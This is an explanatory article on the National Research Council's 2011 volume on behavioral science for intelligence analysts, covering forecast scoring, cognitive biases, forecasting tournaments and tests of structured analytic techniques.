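# "Intelligence Analysis: Behavioral and Social Scientific Foundations" (National Research Council, 2011)

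## What the volume is and why it was commissioned

*Intelligence Analysis: Behavioral and Social Scientific Foundations* (National Research Council, 2011) contains thirteen signed papers on what psychology, political science, management research and neighboring fields can offer U.S. government intelligence analysts. The editors were Baruch Fischhoff, a decision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Cherie Chauvin, who directed the study and had earlier worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Council was then the operating arm of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government on scientific questions.

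In the volume, "the intelligence community" means the US government agencies that collect and analyze intelligence, of which there were sixteen in 2011. Analysts interpret the collected information and explain its meaning to the officials who make decisions, whom the agencies call customers.

### Who asked for the work

The Office of Analytic Integrity and Standards requested the study. It sits under the Director of National Intelligence, who is responsible for integrating the agencies' work. According to the National Research Council, the request came in 2008, a year after the Director issued standards for analytic work, known as Directive 203. The Council formed a committee of thirteen scholars, chaired by Fischhoff, and the Director's office supported the study with a grant.

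The office wanted the committee to gather and assess research on the problems analysts have in making judgments, alone and in groups, and in communicating their conclusions. It also wanted the committee to assess the analytic processes that the agencies use or might use. The committee was to recommend changes in practice, but only "to the extent the evidence warrants". It was also to propose future research and identify possible obstacles to using it.

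Two failures form the background to the study, though neither appears in its charge. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) traces the pressure for change to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the fruitless search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Both exposed, among other things, how little the agencies consulted one another.

Iraq was the more damaging of the two for analysts. The agencies had set out their views in a 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal written judgment by the whole intelligence community on a major question. The Bush administration cited that estimate while building support for action against Baghdad (Association of Former Intelligence Officers [AFIO], 2014). The agencies were wrong in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. They had collected little good information, made serious errors in analyzing it, and failed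 to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumption.

In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence, with a specific mandate to improve the quality of analysis. The director's office therefore had an obvious reason to consult research on judgment. It also had a largely new workforce to train, since more than half of all analysts had joined after 2001.

The committee blamed both the agencies and academics for the fact that nobody had asked earlier. For most of their history the agencies had concentrated on armies and weapons and built up little expertise in human behavior. Academic psychologists preferred controlled experiments to applications, and the social conflicts of the late twentieth century had distanced universities from the intelligence agencies. The committee named one exception, Richards Heuer, whose *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999)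 brought research on judgment to analysts. Heuer and his associates also persuaded the agencies to adopt structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and open to challenge. The agencies never systematically tested whether the techniques worked.

### A joint report and a set of signed papers

The committee produced two books that carry different authority. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) is the consensus report, and its conclusions and recommendations are those of the whole committee. The companion volume supplies the more detailed evidence, and each author is responsible only for his or her own paper.

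Thirteen outside reviewers read the papers in draft. They included the political scientist Robert Jervis and John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces National Intelligence Estimates. The National Research Council did not ask them to endorse the papers, and they did not see the final drafts. A claim about analysts can therefore be attributed to the National Academies as an institution only if it appears in the consensus report. A claim found only in a signed chapter is the view of the one or two experts who wrote it.

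*The Challenge of Intelligence Analysis*, a review from RIEAS, a research institute in Athens, called the volume "a unique and extremely informative guide" and a major contribution to the question of how agencies can use behavioral research. This praise is for the volume's usefulness to practitioners and doesn't establish whether the individual chapters are right.

The consensus report contains five recommendations, all addressed to the Director of National Intelligence, who should:

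1. apply the findings and evidentiary standards of the behavioral and social sciences to analytic methods, the workforce, collaboration and communication;
2. adopt scientifically validated analytic methods and evaluate how well every method performs;
3. use evidence-based methods to recruit, select, train, motivate and retain analysts;
4. require empirical evaluation of the procedures that are supposed to help analysts collaborate;
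5. introduce evidence-based protocols to make sure that analysts and customers understand one another.

The committee attached eighteen immediate actions to these recommendations. Some are modest, such as a guide to analytic methods and short academic assignments for analysts. Others would change daily work much more, such as including a numerical probability in every forecast and holding an "Analytical Olympics" in which analysts and methods compete to give the best probabilities for well-specified events.

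The committee expected these changes to cost little and cause little disruption, partly because it recognized that many people in the agencies were tired of reorganization. The low cost is plausible. The larger risk, which the National Research Council acknowledged, is that when an agency gathers evidence to learn from its mistakes, critics can use that evidence against it. For that reason, the committee wanted the Director to personally sponsor the evaluations and receive the results.

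### What analysts do

Thomas Fingar, who wrote the volume's opening chapter, had been deputy director of national intelligence for analysis and chairman of the National Intelligence Council. He estimates that the intelligence community has roughly 100,000 employees, about 20 percent of them analysts. The analysts include photo interpreters, specialists in intercepted signals or foreign weapons, and people who follow a country's politics or economy.

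According to Fingar, the purpose of analysis is to provide warning, reduce uncertainty and identify opportunities. Warning mostly means telling officials what could happen while they still have time to act. Analysis often reduces uncertainty through explanation. Once American officials had decided to work with the Chinese government to halt missile sales to the Middle East, they needed insight into how to stop the sales rather than more reports confirming past ones. As for opportunities, Fingar suggests that finding one exploitable weakness in an adversary's new weapon may be more useful than a complete description of it.

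Analysts who once had weeks or months to answer a question now often have days or hours, and the questions have become harder. An official who might have asked what Moscow wanted during the Cold War may now ask whether an insurgency is fundamentally tribal, religious or economic, and may want an answer precise enough to use in stopping a shipment or freezing a bank account. Analysts also tell collectors what to look for, and a few times a year at most they contribute to a National Intelligence Estimate.

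Fingar concludes that usefulness often matters more than precision. The more "timely, targeted, and trusted" analysis is, the more it helps, and even a brilliant paper is of little use if it doesn't inform the decision.

His best example concerns a program that paid local militias to guard Iraqi oil pipelines. Several officials assessing the program noted with pleasure that insurgents had not attacked one section for more than six weeks. An intelligence analyst pointed out that the pipeline was already out of commission, which was probably why insurgents had left it alone.

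That analyst made no forecast and stated no probability, so probably no scoring system would have given credit for the remark. This supports Fingar's view of the job. But usefulness has a weakness as a standard, because the customer judges it and can find a prompt, confident answer very useful for a while even if it is wrong. Officials made heavy use of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, for example. Gary McClelland argues in a later chapter for keeping score of analysts' judgments, and the committee took the same position.

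Fingar also argues that the aim of National Intelligence Estimates is clarity, not consensus. He is correcting a common impression, reflected in AFIO's description of them as the intelligence community's means of conveying its consensus views. When analysts reach different judgments by sound methods, Fingar says, the estimate should set out each one in both the summary and the text. He concedes that this did not always happen before the National Intelligence Council moved under the Director of National Intelligence.

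Fingar is less detached about the reforms that followed 2004 because he helped design them. The 9/11 Commission had called for centers that would bring together analysts working on the same subject, but the Director's office decided against building more of them. Fingar and his colleagues judged that analysts would lose more in insight and trust by moving away from their customers than they would gain by sitting together. They left analysts in their home agencies and tried to connect them through a catalog of analysts' expertise, a joint introductory course that more than 3,000 new analysts completed, and A-Space, a shared online workspace for classified material. Fingar admits that keeping the units separate also preserved some unnecessary duplication and old rivalries.

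He reports that the early results looked "workable and worthwhile", but states in a footnote that he made many of the decisions himself and that his judgments of their effect are "largely subjective and impressionistic". The caution is warranted, because his firmest evidence is that 90 percent of eligible analysts opened A-Space accounts in less than a year. That shows they were interested in the tool, but not whether it improved their analysis. The consensus report recommends evaluating A-Space rigorously.

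### The thirteen chapters

After Fingar's introduction the volume has three parts, on methods, analysts and organizations.

| Part | Chapter and author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1. Thomas Fingar | The agencies and the analyst's job |
| Methods | 2. Edward Kaplan | Operations research |
| | 3. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita | Game theory |
| | 4. Gary McClelland | Signal detection theory and scorekeeping |
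| | 5. Kiron Skinner | Qualitative analysis |
| Analysts | 6. Barbara Spellman | Individual reasoning |
| | 7. Hal Arkes and James Kajdasz | Intuitive theories of behavior |
| | 8. Reid Hastie | Teams |
| | 9. Catherine Tinsley | Relations between groups |
| Organizations | 10. Baruch Fischhoff | Communication |
| | 11. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers | Accountability |
| | 12. Steve Kozlowski | Workforce |
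| | 13. Amy Zegart | Obstacles to organizational change |

Operations research, Kaplan's subject, is the mathematical study of how organizations get things done. It suits questions about capabilities better than questions about intentions. For example, it can help estimate how long a government would take to build a nuclear weapon, but it cannot reveal whether the government wants one. One of Kaplan's tools is Little's Theorem, L = λW, in which the average number of things in progress (L) equals the rate at which new ones start (λ) multiplied by the average time each lasts (W). If ten terror plots began every year, and each ran for six months before the plotters acted, gave up or were caught, about five would be under way at any moment. Because plotters hide both inputs, Kaplan proposes inferring the number of undetected plots from how busy undercover agents are. He found little evidence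 that the agencies regularly used operations research in analysis.

Skinner recommends a method from political science called the Strategic Perspective. The analyst identifies the coalition a leader needs to stay in power, then asks which policies would hold it together. Skinner applies the method to two intelligence failures, the Iranian revolution of 1979 and India's nuclear tests of 1998. In the Indian case, the Bharatiya Janata Party had campaigned on nuclear testing, which pleased its nationalist base, but American analysts discounted the pledge as campaign rhetoric. Skinner's reading is persuasive, but she chose both cases knowing how they ended, and she acknowledges the advantage of hindsight. A fair test would also include leaders who made similar promises to similar coalitions and did not keep them.

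Kozlowski advises hiring for traits that barely change in adulthood, such as general cognitive ability and conscientiousness, and training for knowledge and skills, which do change. The advice draws on a meta-analysis of 92 studies covering 19,319 organizations, which found a correlation of 0.20 between such personnel practices and organizational performance. Organizations one standard deviation higher in their use of the practices had a gross return on assets of 9.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent. Kozlowski grants that the direction of causation is unsettled, since successful firms can also afford better personnel departments. The result is also hard to apply to intelligence agencies, which have no return on assets and would first need another measure of how well their analysts perform.

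## Measuring whether analysts are right

The public judges the intelligence community largely on two events, the attacks of September 11 and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. McClelland, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, considers two such prominent cases a poor guide to everyday performance. Analysts get no credit for the many countries they correctly judged to have no such weapons, and two cases are too few to show whether a new method has improved analysis. He expects a full record to make the agencies look better than their reputation. He proposes keeping one with signal detection theory, which grew out of military research on spotting aircraft by radar and later spread to medical diagnosis.

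### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory assumes that either something is going on (a signal) or nothing is (noise), and that the analyst either warns or stays quiet. Warning of a real event is a hit, and failing to warn of one is a miss. Warning when there is no event is a false alarm, and staying quiet in that case is correct. The hit rate is the share of real events that the analyst warned of, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that the analyst warned of.

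Evidence is usually inconclusive and varies in strength, so an analyst needs a threshold for how strong it must be to issue a warning. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate, which is the share of events that draw a warning, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Someone who guesses stays on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The further the curve bows above the diagonal, the better the analyst can tell events from non-events. Changing the threshold moves the analyst along the curve but doesn't change this ability.

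The usual measure of skill is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Suppose one analyst has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.50, while another has rates of 0.50 and 0.16. Since z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is about 1 for both. They are equally good at telling events from non-events, and the second is simply more reluctant to warn. An agency that promoted the first for catching more threats, or the second for crying wolf less often, would be rewarding a preference and not a skill. (The formula assumes bell curves of equal width for events and non-events, which an agency would have to check against its own data.)

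Percentage correct is a much worse measure because it depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases examined. McClelland's example is a company that believes 2 percent of its employees use drugs. Its test has a hit rate of 95 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent. Among 1,000 employees, the expected results are:

| | Drug user | Not a user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
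| Positive test | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Negative test | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 people who test positive are users, or 28 percent. The test gives the right result for 950 of the 1,000 people, or 95 percent. A company that skipped the test and declared everyone clean would be right 98 percent of the time but would catch no users.

Terrorism is far rarer than drug use. If one airline passenger in 100,000 were a terrorist, the same excellent test would produce more than 5,000 false alarms for every terrorist it caught. Warnings can still be useful. In the drug example, acting on a positive result makes sense if missing a user is more than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly suspecting someone (49 divided by 19). Officials have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and McClelland hopes the theory will help analysts explain to them why so many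 warnings about rare events are false alarms.

McClelland also uses the theory to connect the failures over 9/11 and Iraq. In experiments, people move their thresholds when there is a change in how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. He suggests that the agencies did the same, so that missing the 9/11 attacks helped produce the false alarm over Iraq. He sees the same pattern in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the USS Stark failed to detect two incoming Iraqi missiles, which killed 37 sailors. The next year the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

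This is plausible, but McClelland offers it as speculation. One would also expect one miss followed by one false alarm from analysts with poor information and a fixed threshold, and the information on Iraq was poor. Distinguishing the two explanations would require hit and false alarm rates from before and after 2001, which nobody recorded.

### How good forecasters are

When people state probabilities instead of simply warning or not, researchers measure their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, of ten events given a 90 percent chance, nine should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on 30 days in 100, has perfect calibration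 but no discrimination.

Arkes and Kajdasz use both measures to dispute the intuition that confident predictions are likely to be correct. In one study, 198 physicians estimated three measures of heart function before inserting a catheter that would reveal the true values. Their confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy. The more experienced physicians were more confident but no more accurate.

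The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, co-author of the volume's chapter on accountability. In a study published in 2005, he asked 284 professionals to predict such things as whether apartheid would survive and whether Quebec would secede. Their forecasts explained only 16 percent of the variation in what happened, and their stated confidence was off by about 15 percentage points. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the professionals barely beat a strategy of giving every outcome an equal chance. Collins also notes that Berkeley undergraduates did far worse, a finding that commentators often leave out even though it shows that expertise had some value.

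Some of Tetlock's experts, the "hedgehogs," explained the world through one big idea, while others, the "foxes," improvised from many. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they changed their minds faster when events went against them. Hedgehogs were more inclined to argue that a failed forecast had almost come true. Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011) recounts the economist John Cochrane's defense of the hedgehogs, which is that a few basic principles are the only hope in a field as tangled as economic policy. That is a reasonable defense of using principles to understand policy, but it doesn't make the hedgehogs' forecasts any more accurate.

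Simple algorithms beat both groups. An algorithm might simply assume that an event will be as frequent in the next five years as in the last five. Arkes and Kajdasz attribute the algorithms' advantage to consistency, since a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. Some exceptions are justified. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the movies tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. But experts know enough to find reasons for exceptions, and they find too many. Letting people overrule a formula generally makes the predictions worse, though people still have to decide which facts the formula should use.

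Arkes and Kajdasz also report one encouraging exception, an early study of Canadian intelligence analysts who did much better than Tetlock's experts. The full results appeared in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports included a numerical probability for each forecast, and outside experts judged what had happened. In 94 percent of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50 percent to something that happened or below 50 percent to something that didn't.

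Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The score breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = variation in outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

For the Canadian analysts, this was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240), compared with about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's experts. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policy makers.

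Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, welcomed the study but doubted the comparison. The Canadians forecast less than a year ahead in 96 percent of cases, whereas Tetlock had often asked his experts about five years or more. The Canadians also had to defend their forecasts to their managers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. The coders had rated the difficulty of each question after the fact, when any outcome can seem easy to have foreseen.

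A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration and discrimination, though the forecasts were underconfident. It found no support for attributing the results to easy topics, partly because the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest. This is only a partial answer, because key judgments are important but not necessarily hard.

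Officials working without such review have done much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) covers 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have received by answering "50 percent" to everything. They were answering a survey quickly and on their own, whereas the Canadian forecasts were carefully prepared by an analyst, a manager and often several colleagues. This difference is a good reason to score finished analysis separately from the intuitions of the people who write it.

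### Whether agencies can keep score

The case for scorekeeping depends on forecasts being specific enough to score. McClelland searched recent unclassified National Intelligence Estimates and found few of the probability words that the estimates themselves define, and many uses of "could", which no event can contradict. The Canadian reports were better, but many of their judgments still fell outside the scoring system. Of 3,881 judgments, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had numerical probabilities. After further exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 39 percent of the original judgments. A quarter of the total were explanations of past or current events, which Fingar values but a Brier score does not measure.

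Vaguely worded forecasts can still be scored for accuracy. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) had several people read a report and write down the probability that its wording implied. One estimate said outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq, and five readers put the implied probability that they would not be at between 70 and 85 percent. When readers disagree widely, the forecast was too vague to mean much, which is itself useful to know. Lehner and colleagues scored 144 forecasts from ten documents this way. They had expected to find analysts under an illusion of accuracy, but the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated and only slightly overconfident.

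Measuring accuracy also requires finding out what happened. Hastie, in the chapter on teams, warns that many outcomes stay unknown for years or forever, and that the government may prevent a predicted event by acting on the warning. His concern about unknown outcomes looks exaggerated for short-range forecasts, since Mandel and Barnes could establish a clear outcome for 80 percent of the forecasts with numerical probabilities. It is much stronger for judgments about a foreign leader's private intentions.

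A warning can look wrong because it prompted action that prevented the event. To check for this, Lehner and colleagues suggest having independent judges sort forecasts by whether they influenced policy, then comparing the accuracy of the groups. They saw no sign of the problem in their own data, but eight of their ten documents came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR, whose forecasts are less likely to prompt government action.

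Finally, feedback has to improve performance. McClelland relies on a study of Dutch weather forecasters, who spent a year learning to state probabilities. Researchers then told them they had been forecasting events too often, and by the end of the second year their accuracy had improved markedly. He also cites American hospitals that joined a confidential system for comparing infection rates. Bloodstream infections in their intensive care units fell by 31 to 43 percent during the 1990s. Neither example isolates the effect of feedback. The Dutch researchers attributed part of the improvement to a year's practice, and the hospitals had other reasons to fight infection.

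Arkes and Kajdasz describe an experiment in which feedback made people's guesses less accurate. Participants saw the grades of 40 students in three courses and guessed which students had graduated with honors. A table gave them the odds, which were 79 percent for a student with three A's, 62 percent for two, 39 percent for one and 19 percent for none. The best strategy was to guess "honors" for anyone with two or more A's, which would be right about 70 percent of the time. People who were told after every guess whether they had been right did significantly worse than people who got no feedback, because after each error they were tempted to abandon this strategy for a cleverer one. Paying people for accuracy also made them less accurate.

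The two findings are compatible because the feedback differed. The Dutch forecasters received a summary of many forecasts, which revealed a consistent error they could correct. The people judging students learned the outcomes one case at a time, which made bad luck hard to distinguish from bad judgment, and they already had the best available rule.

Intelligence agencies mostly get feedback from inquiries after disasters. Tetlock and Mellers say the lesson analysts take from these is "don't make the last mistake", which changes their threshold for raising an alarm but doesn't improve their skill. A useful scorecard would therefore cover dozens or hundreds of forecasts at once. Arkes and Kajdasz partly credit the Canadian analysts' success to feedback on outcomes. This is doubtful, because Mandel and Barnes explain those analysts' caution as a sensible habit where systematic feedback is lacking.

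The best evidence that summary feedback works came later, from the NATO study. A random subset of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Because the assignment was random, the information must have caused the difference. The gain was modest, and the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered "50 percent" every time. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that 91 percent of the improvement came from greater caution. The same advice would have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because they were already too cautious. An agency therefore has to measure its own bias before correcting it, but *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that most intelligence organizations still did not track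 their accuracy.

### The model that was right 90 percent of the time

In one chapter, the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita argues that game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, already passes the test. He cites Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who tested at least one such model more than 1,200 times at the agency and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. The model also hit "the bull's eye" twice as often as the analysts who had supplied its data.

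Readers should know that Bueno de Mesquita invented the model whose success he reports in that passage. He doesn't mention it there. An article from the Hoover Institution, where he holds a post, quotes Feder as saying that the CIA tested "Bueno de Mesquita's model" and found it accurate 90 percent of the time. Feder also says that the forecasts came before the events, which supports Bueno de Mesquita on an important point.

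He also defines neither "accurate" nor "bull's eye". As McClelland explains in the next chapter, a 90 percent success rate means little without the base rate. If governments stuck to their existing policy in nine of every ten cases tested, predicting no change would have done as well. The comparison with the analysts is more impressive because the model and the analysts faced the same questions. The result also fits the evidence on algorithms, since people supplied the facts and a formula combined them consistently. But it doesn't quite test game theory, because a version of the model needs "arbitrary heuristic rules" alongside the theory's axioms, for instance to settle when a game will end, as Bueno de Mesquita explains in *Predicting Policy Choices*. Those rules, or simply asking experts systematic questions, may account for some of the model's success.

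Bueno de Mesquita and Tetlock have argued over what experts' failures imply. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) finds them unsurprising, because expertise means accumulating facts and doesn't include a reliable way of turning them into predictions. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), he offers his prediction about revolution in Egypt as an example of what theory can do without deep knowledge of the country. One success chosen by the forecaster can't settle the disagreement, but an open contest could if the questions, deadlines and scoring rules were fixed beforehand.

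### Forecasting tournaments

The intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), soon held such a contest. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. Overall, they were moderately overconfident, and events they rated 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time. Some, called "superforecasters", were highly accurate. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of online training did significantly better than the rest, which is the kind of evidence the committee had wanted for analytic methods.

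Tetlock and Mellers report that their best teams had Brier scores similar to those of the Canadian analysts over similar periods. They also repeat a *Washington Post* columnist's report that the tournament's methods had beaten the intelligence community's own forecasts. The columnist's report grew into the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent, which *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* corrects. The project's best method of combining forecasts outperformed the analysts, but partly because the analysts' forecasts were combined with a less effective method. The same review found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

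So the tournaments are clearer evidence for training forecasters and pooling their judgments than for replacing analysts. They also leave unsolved a problem that McClelland's theory had made clear, because a Brier score penalizes overestimating and underestimating a danger equally, although governments don't consider the two errors equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers point out that analysts should not expect public praise if their only error was failing to predict World War III.

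Language models now make forecasts of this kind too. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, superforecasters were still ahead of the best models in October 2025. The institute projected at the time that the models would catch up around the end of 2026.

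## How individuals and teams reason

A record of scored forecasts can show that an analyst is overconfident, but not why. In her chapter on individual reasoning, Barbara Spellman, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, looks for the causes. Heuer had already described common fallacies for analysts, but Spellman doubts that such lists help much, because researchers will always find more fallacies and fixing one may produce another. She wants to know what the errors have in common. Experts and novices alike tend to err in the same direction, and most errors persist when people try to correct them.

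### Answering an easier question

Spellman traces many errors to attribute substitution, in which people answer a simpler question in place of a hard one. When asked whether more United Nations members have names beginning with I, N or P, people tend to go by the names that come to mind. Iraq, Iran, India and Israel come easily because they are in the news, but only eight members have names beginning with I, compared with nine each for N and P. The shortcut usually works because common things are usually easier to recall, but it is riskier for an analyst who reads about the same threat every day.

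One kind of substitution is the inside view, in which people predict how something will go by imagining it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was once in a group writing a high-school textbook. After about a year, he asked the members to estimate privately how much longer they needed. Their estimates ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. About 40 percent had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's group finished after eight years. Spellman recommends the "outside view", which bases a prediction on how similar cases turned out.

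Hindsight bias also comes from consulting one's own mind. In several experiments, people read about an obscure battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Researchers told some of them who had won, then asked them to ignore the result. They still rated the outcome they had heard as the more likely one, and they expected people who hadn't heard it to guess the same. Because of this bias, critics blame analysts for missing what now looks obvious, and analysts learn little from a surprise that they think they half expected.

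People also want a coherent story, and once they have one they undervalue and misremember whatever doesn't fit. Someone who reads that John held the glass and that the glass broke may later remember reading that John broke it. This makes bad information hard to remove. People can discount three reports that share a source if they know this beforehand, but not if they find out after the reports have become part of the story.

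Experts are especially prone to treating each case as unique, so they find too many exceptions to a formula. Agencies may reward them for it, since anyone can predict that things will go as they did before. But experts are also better at seeing which similarities matter, and the outside view depends on that skill because someone has to decide which earlier cases resemble the current one.

Spellman's most useful example for intelligence work concerns two informants:

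| | Easy to uncover | Hard to uncover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant A | 9 of 10 correct (90%) | 5 of 10 correct (50%) | 14 of 20 correct (70%) |
| Informant B | 87 of 100 correct (87%) | 1 of 10 correct (10%) | 88 of 110 correct (80%) |

A is more accurate on both kinds of information, but B looks better overall because 100 of B's 110 reports were easy. If each had supplied equal numbers of easy and hard reports, A would still score 70 percent and B would score about 49. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A deceptive source could produce it deliberately by telling the truth about minor matters and lying about important ones. In a study with a similar structure, unsuspecting participants judged the source like B more reliable and less deceptive. Ten hard reports from each source are too few to prove deception, but an agency that records only a source's overall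 success rate would miss the pattern.

### What experts get wrong

Arkes and Kajdasz also describe the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and underrate their circumstances. In one study, students wrote quiz questions on subjects they knew well and put them to other students, who naturally did badly. Observers who knew that the questioners had picked the subjects still rated them as far more knowledgeable. Analysts risk the same error because they often can't see the pressures on a foreign leader. Richard Nixon's record as a fierce anticommunist, for example, would have been a poor basis for predicting his 1972 visit to China.

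Expert knowledge can also make memory of evidence less reliable. In another study, students of hearing and speech science saw four symptoms of Down's syndrome, and about half made the diagnosis. Twelve days later they saw twelve symptoms and had to say which they had seen before. Those who had missed the diagnosis correctly identified the eight new symptoms, but those who had made it were unsure about the four new symptoms that fitted the syndrome. They remembered their conclusion but could no longer separate the evidence for it from their general knowledge. In a similar study, baseball experts mistakenly remembered reading a sentence that they had only inferred.

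Extra information can also make judgments worse. In one study, 59 graduate students in social work rated how likely various clients were to be child abusers. They gave strong evidence less weight when the researchers had added irrelevant facts, such as that the client was born in Muskegon. This is called the dilution effect. The students apparently averaged all the evidence instead of ignoring the irrelevant facts.

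Arkes and Kajdasz apply these ideas to Egypt's surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. They draw on Uri Bar-Joseph and Arie Kruglanski, who argue that Israeli military intelligence had ample warning but misunderstood it. Its director, Eli Zeira, and its lead analyst on Egypt, Yona Bandman, put the chance of an attack "close to zero" as long as Egypt lacked certain aircraft and missiles. When Egyptian exercises looked unusually realistic, Israeli intelligence assumed they were the annual ones. Both men were impatient with open discussion, and Zeira said that officers who had thought war likely that spring shouldn't expect promotion.

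Threatening dissenters is a bad way to run an intelligence service, whatever the outcome. But this account explains the surprise largely by the personalities of two men, a kind of explanation the chapter itself warns against. It also benefits from hindsight. War didn't come that spring, so Zeira's confidence must have looked justified at the time.

### Testing the remedies

The chapter's simplest remedy, thinking of a reason why one's answer might be wrong, has good experimental support. Asher Koriat and colleagues (1980) had people answer two-option questions and state their confidence. One group also gave a reason for its answer, and another gave a reason why the other option might be right. Giving a contrary reason markedly improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Giving a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people think of those unprompted.

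"Alexander's Question" applies the same idea to a continuing judgment. In 1976 Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked his fellow advisers on swine flu what new data would persuade them that the nation should not be immunized. He got no answer. If someone had asked Zeira and Bandman what would change their minds about Egypt, they would have had to say in advance which evidence would count against their view. Appointing a devil's advocate is less reliable, because a group takes real disagreement more seriously than disagreement that someone has been assigned to voice.

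Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the best-known structured analytic technique, extends the search for contrary evidence to a whole problem. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, from his 1999 book, has eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one.
3. Make a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark whether each item fits each hypothesis.
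4. Refine the matrix and delete evidence that doesn't help to choose between hypotheses.
5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove hypotheses, so that the one with the least evidence against it leads.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would indicate a different outcome.

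Egyptian troops massing near the Suez Canal, for example, would fit both an exercise and an attack, so an analyst would remove this evidence from the matrix in the fourth step.

Heuer called one structured technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Arkes and Kajdasz knew of only a few small tests of structured techniques, with mixed results, and called for more testing.

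Later tests of the analysis of competing hypotheses have had poor results. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave fifty intelligence analysts from the same cohort a problem with a mathematically correct answer. They randomly assigned some to train in the technique and use it, and the rest to use any method they liked, without training. The trained group was marginally less accurate, and its probabilities conformed less well to basic rules such as adding up to 100 percent. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked more closely at the same experiment and found that analysts who used the technique were less likely to take account of relevant base rates.

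The method may be part of the problem, because it has no step for base rates and it counts evidence against a hypothesis but not evidence for it. Suppose exercises are nine times as common as attacks, and a new report is twice as likely if an attack is coming. The report lowers the odds against an attack from 9:1 to 4.5:1, so the chance of an attack is still only about 18 percent. But the matrix may contain one mark against an exercise and none against an attack, which makes an attack look like the better hypothesis.

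Real evidence is also less trustworthy than the numbers in that experiment. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) therefore tested the technique with 227 participants, using evidence that varied in source reliability and content credibility, and again found no advantage.

Simple arithmetic worked much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent. An agency could do this without retraining its analysts, as long as they stated probabilities as numbers.

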